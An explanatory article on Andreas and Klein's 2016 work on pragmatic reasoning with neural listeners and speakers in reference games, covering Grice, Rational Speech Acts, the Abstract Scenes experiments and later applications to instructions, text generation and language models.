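# Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein on pragmatics with neural listeners and speakers

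## The reference game and reasoning about a listener

*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016), by Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein of the University of California, Berkeley, is about a program that describes a picture so that a person can tell it apart from a similar one. Pragmatics is how what a speaker conveys depends on context and purpose as well as on the literal meaning of the words.

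The paper opens with a cartoon scene that has an owl in it. One true description of the scene is "the owl is wearing a hat", and another is "the owl is sitting in the tree". But suppose a listener sees this picture (the target) beside a second one (the distractor), which has no tree, and has to work out which of the two the speaker means. The sentence about the tree identifies the target, while the sentence about the hat probably leaves the listener unsure.

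Andreas and Klein turn this situation into a reference game with five steps:

1. Both players see two candidates.
2. The speaker secretly receives one of them, picked at random, as the target.
3. The speaker produces a description, which the listener sees.
4. The listener chooses a candidate.
5. If the choice matches the target, both players win.

A listener who ignores the description and guesses can expect to win 50% of the time. A misleading description can lower a listener's score below that.

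In the slides for a talk on the paper, Andreas and Klein justify the reference game, a guessing game about cartoons, with everyday sentences such as "Do you know what time it is?" and "Some of the children played in the park." Someone who asks the first wants to be told the time, and most people who hear the second conclude that some of the children did not play. In both cases the hearer works out the message by considering why someone would have chosen those words. The reference game isolates that step and makes it easy to score.

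### Grice's maxims

The classic account of how hearers do this comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines someone asking after a mutual friend who now works in a bank. The reply is that the friend is getting on quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark literally means only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but the hearer takes it to mean much more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal.

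Grice explains this by proposing that people treat conversation as cooperative and expect each contribution to suit the conversation's purpose. He sorts the more specific expectations into four groups of maxims. Under quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Under quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for. Under relation, they should be relevant, a requirement Grice admitted was hard to spell out. Under manner, they should speak clearly, briefly, in good order and without ambiguity. If a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for an interpretation on which the speaker was cooperating.

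In the owl game, the hat sentence satisfies Grice's maxim of quality because it is true, but it violates the maxim of quantity because it gives too little information to pick out the target. No one could tell that from the target picture alone. Grice stated his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information as effectively as possible, and he conceded that this was too narrow. But the reference game has exactly this purpose, which helps explain why it appealed to people who wanted to express Grice's ideas mathematically.

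### Rational Speech Acts

The best-known attempt to do so is Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a family of probabilistic models in which speakers and listeners choose and interpret words by reasoning about each other. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the basic version. It has three layers, here in the notation of a later tutorial, slightly simplified, with *o* for an object and *w* for a word:

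- Literal listener: L0(o | w) ∝ P(o) × true(w, o)
- Reasoning speaker: S1(w | o) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(o | w) − cost(w)))
- Pragmatic listener: L1(o | w) ∝ P(o) × S1(w | o)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One calculates the right-hand side for every option and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. P(*o*) is the prior, the probability that the speaker would want to refer to object *o*. true(*w*, *o*) equals 1 if word *w* fits object *o* and 0 if it does not.

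The literal listener (L0) rules out the objects that the word does not fit and spreads its belief over the rest. The reasoning speaker (S1), sometimes called the rational or pragmatic speaker, prefers words that would lead L0 to the right object and that take little effort to say. The number α sets how strongly S1 prefers the better word. The pragmatic listener (L1) works backwards from the word to the object that would have been most likely to make S1 choose it.

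The tutorial *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one of four words, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All objects are equally likely beforehand, all words have the same cost, and α is 1. Under those settings, the speaker's formula simplifies so that S1 chooses each word in proportion to the chance that L0 would then pick the right object.

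Suppose the speaker says "blue". L0 gives each of the two blue objects probability 1/2. When the target is the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give L0 an even chance of choosing correctly, so S1 uses "blue" with probability 1/2. When the target is the blue circle, "blue" gives L0 an even chance, but "circle" makes the correct choice certain. "Circle" is twice as likely to succeed, so S1 uses it with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. L1 divides the two probabilities of "blue", 1/2 and 1/3, by their sum, 5/6, which gives the blue square probability 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

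| Object | L0 after "blue" | S1's chance of saying "blue" | L1 after "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The listener's preference for the square comes entirely from the words the speaker didn't use, since the dictionary meaning of "blue" doesn't favour squares.

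The strength of L1's inference depends on both α and the prior. Raising α to 2 makes the speaker favor informative words more strongly, and L1's belief in the blue square rises to about 0.71. The prior can outweigh the inference. With α at 1, L1 would still choose the circle after hearing "blue" if it had thought beforehand that the circle was more than one and a half times as likely a topic as the blue square.

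Scontras and colleagues also match Grice's maxims to the three factors in the speaker's formula, which are whether the word is true of the object (quality), how few objects it fits (quantity) and how little effort it takes to say (manner). The maxim of relation has no factor of its own, but Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, treats it as partly covered by informativeness.

Frank and Goodman tested whether people behave like this by recruiting 745 people online and giving each a single trial with three objects. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, which measured the prior. A third group heard a real word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' bets at 0.99.

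The listener figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that only about 17% of the original trials were like the blue-square example, where reasoning about the speaker could single out an object. In many of the others, the word fitted only one object or reasoning could not have helped. In their three new experiments, RSA predicted listeners' choices no better than a plain literal listener, a model that uses word meanings and the measured prior but has no model of the speaker. Listeners showed signs of pragmatic reasoning in only 2 of 24 conditions, and telling them a story in which they had to disarm a bomb made little difference. The people in the speaker's role, however, did choose informative words.

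This is less damaging than it sounds for anyone who wants to build a speaker, because the speaker is the part of the model that held up. Degen notes that researchers usually regard L0 as a "dummy" component that anchors the calculation, without claiming that such listeners exist. But if people who play a one-off game online do listen more or less literally, L0 is roughly the right listener for a speaker to plan for. This conclusion extrapolates from one-word messages about coloured shapes, and full sentences about crowded scenes could well be different.

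### Imitating players or modelling listeners

The worked example leaves out most of the work, which is supplying the four words and writing down which objects each one fits. RSA doesn't help with this; as Degen puts it, the framework is not a theory of alternatives, and the researcher plugs them in. This is quick for three shapes, but there is no list of everything a speaker might say about a cartoon with an owl, a tree, a hat and two children. Andreas and Klein divide earlier attempts to solve this problem into two groups, which they call direct and derived.

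In the direct approach, a model learns context-sensitive description by imitation. Researchers collect examples of people describing a target for a listener and train the model, which contains no listener, to produce similar descriptions. FitzGerald, Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Learning Distributions over Logical Forms for Referring Expression Generation*, trained a model to learn which logical expressions people use to single out a given set of coloured blocks. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, applied the direct approach to objects in photographs. Their method beat earlier ones that took no account of the other objects a description might fit.

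A direct model learns vocabulary and sentence structure from data, so nobody has to write a grammar for it, but Mao and colleagues had to assemble a large new collection of descriptions that people had written to tell objects apart. Ordinary captions will not do, because their writers were looking at one picture and had no distractor in mind. Andreas and Klein object that suitable data is scarce and that a direct model needs it for the exact task it will perform.

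The derived approach starts with a model of a listener. It produces context-sensitive descriptions by working out how that listener would respond to each thing the speaker might say. RSA takes this approach, as does *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Generating Spatial Descriptions* (Golland, Liang and Klein, 2010), whose third author also co-wrote the 2016 paper.

Golland and colleagues worked with 43 computer models of furnished rooms, each holding 22 objects on average. The speaker had to identify one object by its position relative to another. In their running example, the target is a vase (O1) that stands on a table (O3), to the right of a third object (O2). "Right of O2" is true of both the vase and the table, while "on O3" is true only of the vase. A literal speaker that chooses at random between these two descriptions succeeds three times in four with a literal listener, because the listener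 always picks the vase when it hears "on O3" but only half the time when it hears "right of O2". A speaker that first checks each description against a model of the listener says "on O3" and always succeeds.

They then tested their speakers on human listeners, who had to click on the object they thought the description meant. They built two pairs of speakers. Both speakers in a pair used the same kind of knowledge about words, but only one also used a listener model.

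| Speaker | Success with human listeners |
|---|---|
| Any true description, at random | 4.6% |
| Same word meanings, with a literal listener model | 33.7% |
| Learned from human descriptions | 38.4% |
| Same human data, with a learned listener model | 52.6% |
| Human speakers | 41.4% |

Consulting a listener helped in both pairs, and so did learning from data. The best program did both and beat the human speakers, but the comparison favored the program because the people could not speak freely. They had to pick a preposition from a menu and click on a second object.

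The method depends on searching that menu, so it does not extend to free English sentences, which nobody can list in full. The basic descriptions consisted of one of ten prepositions and one object. A small hand-written grammar allowed longer ones, such as "right of O2 and on O3" or "on something that is right of O2", and the program found the best description by going through every one up to a fixed length. Longer descriptions raised success only from 51.8% to 54.5% on the scenes set aside for that test. The program also knew the exact position of every object in the room. The learned listener had learned from people playing the speaker's part in the game, so this derived system needed the special data of the direct approach as well as a grammar.

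By 2016, language models offered a better source of sentences. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Choosing tokens one after another according to those probabilities produces whole sentences, and multiplying the probabilities together gives a score for how likely a sentence is. A model that also takes a picture as input can write captions. Such captioning systems learned from ordinary captions, with no grammar, and wrote fluent and mostly accurate sentences. They did not take distractors into account, so a system captioning the owl scene had no basis for mentioning the tree rather than the hat.

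Andreas and Klein wanted to combine the fluency and range of these systems with the listener model of the derived approach. They set out to learn a speaker and a listener from ordinary captions, without a hand-written grammar or any examples of people playing the game, and to use reasoning to choose between the hat and the tree.

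## The 2016 model and its tests with human listeners

Andreas and Klein needed a large, varied set of pictures with ordinary captions to test their idea, so they used Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,020 cartoons of children playing outdoors. To make it, Zitnick and Parikh (2013, *Bringing Semantics Into Focus Using Visual Abstraction*) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to compose 1,002 scenes from 80 pieces of clip art. Other workers described each scene in a sentence or two, and could call the boy Mike and the girl Jenny. A third group read the descriptions, without seeing the originals, and composed ten new scenes for each.

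Each scene comes with up to six captions, including their writers' misspellings and grammatical errors, and a record of which objects it contains and where they are. The 2016 system works from this record and never processes the drawing itself. It represents each scene as a list of zeros and ones that mark which objects and actions are present.

### A listener and a speaker learned from captions

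The system is a set of small neural networks, which are functions with numerical settings (weights) that training adjusts. Two of them are encoders, each of which converts features into a vector (a list of numbers) only by multiplying them by a table of weights. One encodes a scene, and the other encodes a sentence, whose features are the words and short word sequences in it.

The literal listener (L0) adds a ranker, which takes the vectors *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the two scenes and *e*_d for the description:

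- sᵢ = w · relu(A eᵢ + B e_d), for scene i = 1 or 2
- L0(i | description) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

A, B and w are weights, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The score sᵢ measures how well the description fits scene i. The second line turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from the talk slides, L0 is given the description "Mike is holding a baseball bat" and assigns a probability of 0.87 to one scene and 0.13 to the other.

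To train L0, Andreas and Klein gave it each caption with the scene it described and a second scene picked at random from the training set. They adjusted the weights to raise the probability that L0 would choose the captioned scene. Any other scene could serve as the distractor, so they did not need to collect pairs of easily confused scenes.

The literal speaker (S0) joins the scene encoder to a describer, which writes a sentence word by word. At each step the describer uses the scene vector, the last word and an unordered record of earlier words to assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the captions that people wrote. S0 receives one scene at a time, so it has no information about a distractor.

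### Choosing what to say

The obvious way to win the game is to find the sentence that gives L0 the highest probability of choosing the target. Golland and colleagues could do this by trying every description their small grammar allowed, but free English has too many possible sentences to try. For example, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a captioning system on the same collection with a vocabulary of 2,685 words, which allows about 10³⁴ different ten-word strings.

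Some scoring methods allow a shortcut. If each word contributed separately to the total, a program could build the best sentence piece by piece and discard bad beginnings. L0's score doesn't split up this way, because the ranker scores the sentence as a whole. Andreas and Klein therefore settled for a good sentence from a limited sample. Their reasoning speaker (S1) works in three steps:

1. Draw a number of sentences from S0, which receives only the target.
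2. Give each sentence *d* the score S0(d | target)^λ × L0(target | d, both scenes)^(1−λ).
3. Say the sentence with the highest score.

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of S0's score relative to L0's. It ranges from 0, where only the listener's score counts, to 1, where only the literal speaker's does.

The score includes S0's rating of each candidate, even though S0 also supplied the candidates, because L0 is a learned model and makes mistakes. Choosing whatever L0 scores highest may produce a string of words that gets exactly the right response from L0 but that no person would say. Neural networks that classify images are known for errors of this kind. Including S0 lowers the score of such strings, much as the cost term in RSA lowers the score of some words.

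This protects the system only against sentences that sound wrong. Lazaridou and colleagues found a subtler failure when they trained a speaker and a listener together. Their speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target, so its descriptions were always fluent and accurate. In one game it chose "Mike has a hat", which was equally true of both pictures. The learned listener still picked the right one because training had given the phrase a meaning that only the two models shared, while a human could only guess. The 2016 system is less likely to fail this way because L0 and S0 learn from human captions and are never trained together. But a fluent sentence could still exploit a quirk of L0, so only tests with people can show whether the descriptions work.

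Andreas and Klein also relate the two scores to Grice's maxims. They assign quality and relation to L0, which favors descriptions that lead to the right choice, and manner to S0, which favors the way people normally write. They assign quantity to both, since L0 penalizes sentences that give too little information and S0 penalizes those that give too much. Longer sentences tend to score lower under S0 because each extra word multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one.

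The model matches the maxim of quality least well. L0 only compares two scenes, so a partly false sentence can score well if it fits the distractor even worse. One of the paper's four randomly chosen outputs is "the dog is standing beside jenny". Andreas and Klein concede that this is not a perfect description, though it does identify the scene.

### A worked example

Suppose the target shows Mike with a baseball bat, the distractor has no bat, and the sun is shining in both. S0 produces three candidates. The probabilities in the S0 and L0 columns are invented for illustration, and the last three columns give the resulting scores.

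| Candidate | S0 | L0 | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mike is holding a baseball bat" | 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| "the sun is in the sky" | 10⁻³ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| A garbled sentence | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

With λ at 0, the garbled sentence scores highest because L0 happens to give it the highest probability. At 0.02, the bat sentence scores highest. Its S0 probability raised to the power 0.02 is 0.76, its L0 probability raised to the power 0.98 is 0.90, and the product is 0.68. At 0.2, the sentence about the sun scores highest, although it is useless for this pair.

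A weight as small as 0.02 can matter because S0's probabilities vary much more than L0's. S0 rates the bat sentence 10,000 times as likely as the garbled one. Raising both probabilities to the power 0.02 shrinks that ratio to about 1.2, which is still enough to outweigh L0's slightly higher probability for the garbled sentence. With these numbers, the bat sentence scores highest for any λ between about 0.008 and 0.08.

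The example exaggerates the danger, because S0 would almost never produce a sentence with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in a hundred tries. Sampling therefore already removes most nonsense, and the outputs that Andreas and Klein print for one pair of scenes are accordingly less nonsensical. With λ at 0 the system produced "a hamburger on the ground", at 0.1 "mike is holding the burger", and at 0.2 "the airplane is in the sky".

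To choose λ, Andreas and Klein sampled ten sentences for each of 100 pairs and had people rate all 1,000 for accuracy and fluency, so they could work out how the sentences selected by any given λ would score. Using the listener alone gave the highest accuracy but less fluent English. Putting a very small weight on S0 restored nearly all the fluency and reduced accuracy only slightly. At the value they chose, 0.02, the sentences averaged 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, the same as sentences from S0 alone.

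### Results with human listeners

Andreas and Klein held out 1,000 scenes for development, which included choosing λ, and another 1,000 for the final test. From each group they made 200 "all" pairs, whose scenes differed by up to four objects, and 200 "hard" pairs, whose scenes differed by exactly one. Mechanical Turk workers played the listener. For the final test, the reasoning speaker drew 100 samples per description.

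| Speaker | All pairs (test) | Hard pairs (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker (S0) | 64% | 53% |
| Method of Mao and colleagues | 69% | 58% |
| Reasoning speaker (S1) | 81% | 68% |

Since guessing gives 50%, the literal speaker was almost no help on hard pairs. We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that each listener either learns the answer from the description or picks at random. On that assumption, listeners learned the answer from the reasoning speaker's description in 62% of the "all" games, compared with 38% for the baseline from Mao and colleagues and 28% for the literal speaker.

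The paper reports a 17% gain in two places, but for different comparisons. In the introduction, Andreas and Klein write that their system's descriptions led to correct choices 17% more often than those of a recent learned baseline. This is the relative gain over the method of Mao and colleagues, from 69% to 81%, or 12 percentage points. In the results section, they report improvements of 17% on all pairs and 15% on hard ones, which match the percentage-point gaps between the reasoning speaker and S0.

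Unlike S0, the system can also adapt its description of a picture to the distractor shown with it. In one of the paper's examples, it describes a scene as "mike is holding a baseball bat" beside one distractor and as "the snake is slithering away from mike and jenny" beside another.

### How strong were the rivals?

Mao and colleagues had designed their method for photographs with several similar objects. During training, it penalizes the model if a description of one object is also likely for another object in the same photograph. Andreas and Klein rebuilt the method for Abstract Scenes and trained it on ordinary captions, each paired with its own scene and a random distractor, instead of the purpose-written descriptions Mao's team had used. This is a fair test of what the two methods can do without special data, but it doesn't show how well a direct approach would have done with the data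 it was designed for.

*Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to testing that. Su's team paid people to write short phrases contrasting two photographs of aircraft, then trained one speaker that was given only the target photograph and another that was given both. Human listeners identified the target from the first speaker's top phrase 68% of the time and from the second's 82%. The team then applied the 2016 method, using a listener model to re-rank ten phrases from each speaker. Success rose to 94% and 95% respectively, so re-ranking almost eliminated the advantage of using both photographs.

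These figures come from only 100 pairs, and even the speaker that saw one photograph had learned from phrases written for contrast. Still, a second group of researchers had got a large gain from the same method on real photographs. The group also found that a listener trained with random distractors was better at re-ranking the first speaker's phrases than one trained on the contrasting pairs (94% against 87%), which supports the way Andreas and Klein trained L0. The best λ was so close to 0 that Su and colleagues dropped the speaker's score, perhaps because phrases averaging 2.4 words offer few chances for bad English.

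In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Andreas and Klein report a stronger alternative, a speaker with no listener model. They hand-engineered its input to include only the objects that were in the target and missing from the distractor. It scored 78% on all development pairs and 69% on hard ones, against 83% and 73% for the reasoning speaker. S0 scored 66% on all development pairs, so deleting the shared objects achieved 12 of the 17 points that reasoning added. With 200 pairs in each set, the remaining gaps of five and four points could easily be due to chance. The better argument for the reasoning speaker is that it can be used more widely, because the footnote's method requires a list of the objects in each scene, which photographs don't come with.

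### How many sentences to try

Drawing more sentences from S0 improves the choice but takes longer. On the development pairs, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 samples gave accuracies of 66%, 75%, 83% and 85%. With one sample, the reasoning speaker has no alternatives to compare, so it performs the same as S0. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples added two points, a difference that could be due to chance, and Andreas and Klein settled on 100.

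One weakness of the method is that it can't choose a useful sentence unless S0 proposes it, which is why it needs so many samples. In *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested their own version of the 2016 speaker on descriptions of similar bird species. Their version needed 100 samples to match a method that considered the distractor at every word. Training a special listener to do the ranking didn't close the gap, so they concluded that sampling was the bottleneck.

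Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, measured the problem more directly. Their system took the distractors into account when choosing each letter. For 66% of the photographs where their system's caption identified the target and the literal speaker's did not, the successful caption was missing from the literal speaker's 50 most likely captions. They measured success with a learned model, so the figure might differ with human listeners.

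However, ordinary captions do seem to include sentences that distinguish the target from the distractor. Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the speaker in Abstract Scenes, choosing only from captions already written for the target. On a set of difficult pairs, human listeners succeeded 97% of the time when the speaker could see the distractor, and 81% when the speaker had to pick a caption at random. The pairs weren't those used in 2016, and each figure is based on 50 games, so 97% is only a rough guide to how much the 2016 system could have improved.

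### The compiled speaker

Drawing and scoring 100 sentences for every description is slow, so Andreas and Klein asked whether a single network could learn to produce the same descriptions without using a listener. Their "compiled" speaker takes in the vectors for both scenes, with the target first, and writes a caption directly. They trained it on captions from the reasoning speaker, which served as the examples the direct approach had lacked.

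| Number of differences (development pairs) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker (S0) | 50% | 66% | 70% | 78% | 66% |
| Compiled speaker | 44% | 72% | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| Reasoning speaker (S1) | 64% | 86% | 88% | 94% | 83% |

On average, the compiled speaker was not significantly better than S0. It improved on S0 for pairs with two or three differences, but on pairs with one difference, where a speaker most needs to consider the distractor, listeners given its descriptions did no better than guessing.

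Andreas and Klein offer two explanations. The reasoning procedure may be too complicated for a shallow network to approximate. Alternatively, the training examples may have been too easy. Two randomly chosen scenes usually differ in so many ways that almost any caption distinguishes them, so a network can imitate such captions without learning to use the distractor.

The experiments of Mao and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. Their method learned slightly more from confusable objects than from easy ones: its accuracy at finding an object from a human description was 69.9% after training with objects of the same type and 67.7% after training with easier ones. The aircraft speaker that took in both photographs shows that a network can learn to use a distractor when people have written the contrasts for it. But that network was also more powerful than the compiled speaker,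 so its success fits either explanation.

### Limits of the 2016 game

The game has only two candidates, and the speaker knows what the distractor is. In ordinary life, a speaker often has to guess what the listener might confuse the described object with. L0 and the scoring formula would extend easily to more candidates, but S0 would have to propose sentences that rule out several distractors at once, and the sampling problem would probably get worse.

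The system worked from lists of objects, so it didn't have to recognize anything in an image. This mattered less than one might expect, since similar methods also worked on images directly. Lazaridou and colleagues used the drawings themselves, and human listeners succeeded 86% of the time with a re-ranking speaker much like S1, compared with 78% with an ordinary captioning system. Vedantam and colleagues used photographs and raised human accuracy on their hardest pairs from 52.5% to 74.1%. They too used only ordinary captions, but they searched word by word instead of sampling whole sentences.

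The speaker also gets a single utterance, so a confused listener can't ask a question and the speaker can't try again. The model has only one level of reasoning, since S1 plans for a literal listener rather than a pragmatic one (L1). The experiments by Sikos and colleagues suggest that this limit does little harm in one-off games, but it could do more in a longer conversation, where each side learns how the other talks.

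Finally, L0 shows only which scene the listener would choose, not how hard the listener had to work. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) addresses this by training speakers on estimates of where listeners look as they take in a description. In that paper's reference games, success with human listeners rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that modern models trained on images and text still include unnecessary details in such games and often fail to identify the target uniquely.

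## The same method in later systems, from route directions to large language models

The 2016 method needs one model to propose sentences and another to predict how a listener would respond to them. It does not depend on cartoons, and researchers soon applied it to longer and more practical kinds of language. As models improved, however, it became less clear that the listener model was worth using, because a speaker model trained on enough good descriptions might choose a useful one without it.

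### Directions that people can follow

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, applied the method to instructions. Their speaker describes a sequence of actions, such as a route through a building, and succeeds if a listener ends up in the right place. The description has to rule out the other actions the listener might take, rather than a distractor picture.

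The speaker model proposes 20 sentences for each stretch of the route. A listener model, trained to turn instructions into actions, then calculates how likely each sentence is to produce the intended actions. The final score combines the two models' probabilities as in 2016, except that λ is the listener's weight instead of the speaker's.

Mechanical Turk workers tried to follow directions for 50 action sequences in each of four simulated worlds. In SAIL they walked through hallways, and in the other three they mixed the contents of beakers, moved figures or rearranged shapes.

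| Source of the directions | SAIL (hallways) | Alchemy (beakers) | Scene (figures) | Tangrams (shapes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speaker (S0) | 62.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 60.0% |
| Reasoning speaker | 75.2% | 75.3% | 69.3% | 88.0% |
| People | 73.2% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 66.0% |

The plain speaker had learned from instructions that people wrote for these tasks, which is the kind of data the direct approach relies on. Even so, adding a listener more than doubled its success in two of the four worlds. In Tangrams, the reasoning speaker did better than the human writers. In one example, a person and the plain speaker both said to put a shape back without saying where, while the reasoning speaker gave the position.

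A reasoning speaker combines more networks than a plain one, and combining networks often helps by itself. Fried and colleagues therefore compared plain and reasoning speakers that used ten networks each. Reasoning still raised success from 61.9% to 73.4% on SAIL and from 30.7% to 74.7% in Alchemy, so the gain came from consulting a listener.

### Reasoning on the listener's side

The method also works in reverse. A listener can generate several interpretations of an utterance and pick the one that would have been most likely to make a speaker say it. Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues had already built such a listener in *Colors in Context* (2017), for a game with three patches of colour.

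In one round, the patches were an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a brown, and a person said "blue" to pick out the ordinary blue. The literal listener gave the cyan a probability of 91%. The pragmatic listener also considered what else a speaker might have said. A speaker who meant the cyan had several phrases that worked, but other phrases for the ordinary blue, such as "light blue", also tended to make the literal listener choose the cyan. "Blue" was therefore better evidence for the ordinary blue, whose probability rose from 9% to 68%.

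Accuracy over the whole test set rose only slightly, from 85.1% to 87.0%, compared with 91.1% for people. Much of the gain came from averaging the listener's answer with that of a speaker model, which took all three colours as input, whereas the literal listener interpreted the words without them. Monroe and colleagues also found that their reasoning speaker produced descriptions much like those of their plain speaker, which was trained on hundreds of games between people. But they compared only features such as length and the use of comparatives, and did not test whether listeners did better with either speaker.

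When Fried and colleagues combined their listener with a speaker model, its accuracy at following human instructions rose by 0 to 11 points. The largest gains came on routes described in several sentences, where early mistakes compound. They reported results controlling for the number of networks only on shorter SAIL instructions and the other three worlds, where the gains were 0.5 to 3.1 points. People usually try to write clear instructions, which may leave a pragmatic listener little ambiguity to resolve, while pragmatic reasoning has much more to correct in the output of a plain speaker model.

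### Text with no distractor

A program that turns a database entry about a restaurant into a sentence mainly has to avoid leaving things out. As in most writing, there is no distractor and no action for the reader to get right. Given an entry for a cheap, highly rated coffee shop with English food, one plain speaker wrote "Fitzbillies is a family friendly coffee shop located near the river," which omitted the price, the rating and the food.

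Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, a team that again included Andreas and Klein, tried two kinds of listener on this problem:

- A reconstructor takes a finished sentence and predicts the whole database entry. It favours sentences from which a reader could recover every detail.
- A distractor listener compares the real entry with an invented one. The speaker consults it at every word, much as the captioning system of Cohn-Gordon and colleagues did at every letter. For restaurants, the team made the invented entry by deleting the real details and filling in whatever the real entry lacked, such as a nearby Burger King.

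They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written versions. The plain speaker scored 66.5, the distractor method 67.8 and the reconstructor 68.6. Combining two plain speakers gave 65.9, so again the extra network did not explain the gains. On news summaries, both methods gained half a point or less on ROUGE, a similar measure.

These gains are hard to interpret because nobody tested the sentences on readers and BLEU is a poor guide to whether people understand a message. In Fried and colleagues' work on SAIL, BLEU fell from 12.0 to 10.8 while people's success in following the directions rose by 12 points. A count of the missing details is more persuasive. The plain speaker stated the type of food in 88% of the cases where the entry gave one. When Shen and colleagues deleted only the food from the invented entry, the figure rose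 to 100%. The same technique raised the figure for family-friendliness less, from 50% to 57%.

### Language models in both roles

By 2025, a single language model could act as speaker or listener without special training. Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Same Wavelength?* using the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites and a secret number from 0 to 100, and gives a clue of a few words. For 70 on a scale from hot to cold, one person's clue was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.

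Qiu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for their reasoning speaker. They collected 32 clues from a language model acting as S0, used a language model as L0 to estimate how likely each clue was to lead to the right number, and picked a clue with probability proportional to the product of its S0 and L0 scores. The language model gives RSA a source of alternative utterances for almost any topic, which it had lacked.

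The table gives the average distance between the guess and the secret number for clues from Qwen3 32B, an open-weights model. Lower is better. "Step by step" means the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a clue.

| Who guessed | Plain | Plain + RSA | Step by step | Step by step + RSA | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
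| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |

When people did the guessing, the listener model cut the error by 3.6 points, while step-by-step reasoning alone cut it by 1.3. The comparison slightly favors RSA, which chose among 32 clues, while step-by-step reasoning produced only one. But RSA also improved the step-by-step clues, so the explicit calculation was still useful after written reasoning. The human clues had an advantage too, because the researchers collected several for each problem and kept the one that worked best with human guessers.

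RSA did not significantly improve accuracy when the models did the guessing. The largest models were already close to human accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is overconfidence, since the models put nearly all their probability on a few numbers and RSA can do little to reorder such a distribution. The second is that the models had proposed poor alternative clues, but substituting better or worse ones made little difference. The third is that the models already reason pragmatically. In their step-by-step text, they often compared the clue with others the speaker might have given, which is roughly the calculation that RSA would have added.

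### Reference games without an added listener

If language models already weigh alternatives when they interpret clues, they might also do so when they write descriptions. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested this in Llama3-8B-Instruct, using 2,940 games about furniture described in words. They compared the model's probability for each description with its RSA score. The average correlation within a game was about 0.3, and the model tended to prefer merely accurate descriptions to informative ones. No listeners took part, so the study shows only that a small model differed from RSA.

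Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, tested people and models with images of scenes in which the speaker and the listener had different viewpoints. Pairs of people succeeded 87.6% of the time. All the models, including GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, did much worse as both speakers and listeners.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues found that vision-language models, which take in both images and text, are often wordy or ambiguous. Téa Wright and Alane Suhr used that team's images in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (September 2026). When a picture had one prominent object, people found it 88% of the time from descriptions by Molmo-7B, an open model from 2024, and 94% of the time from human descriptions. When the picture had several similar objects, the figures were 63% and 85%, and Molmo's descriptions averaged 17 words while the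 human ones averaged five. These results indicate that the model described objects well enough but distinguished them poorly, much like Andreas and Klein's literal speaker of 2016.

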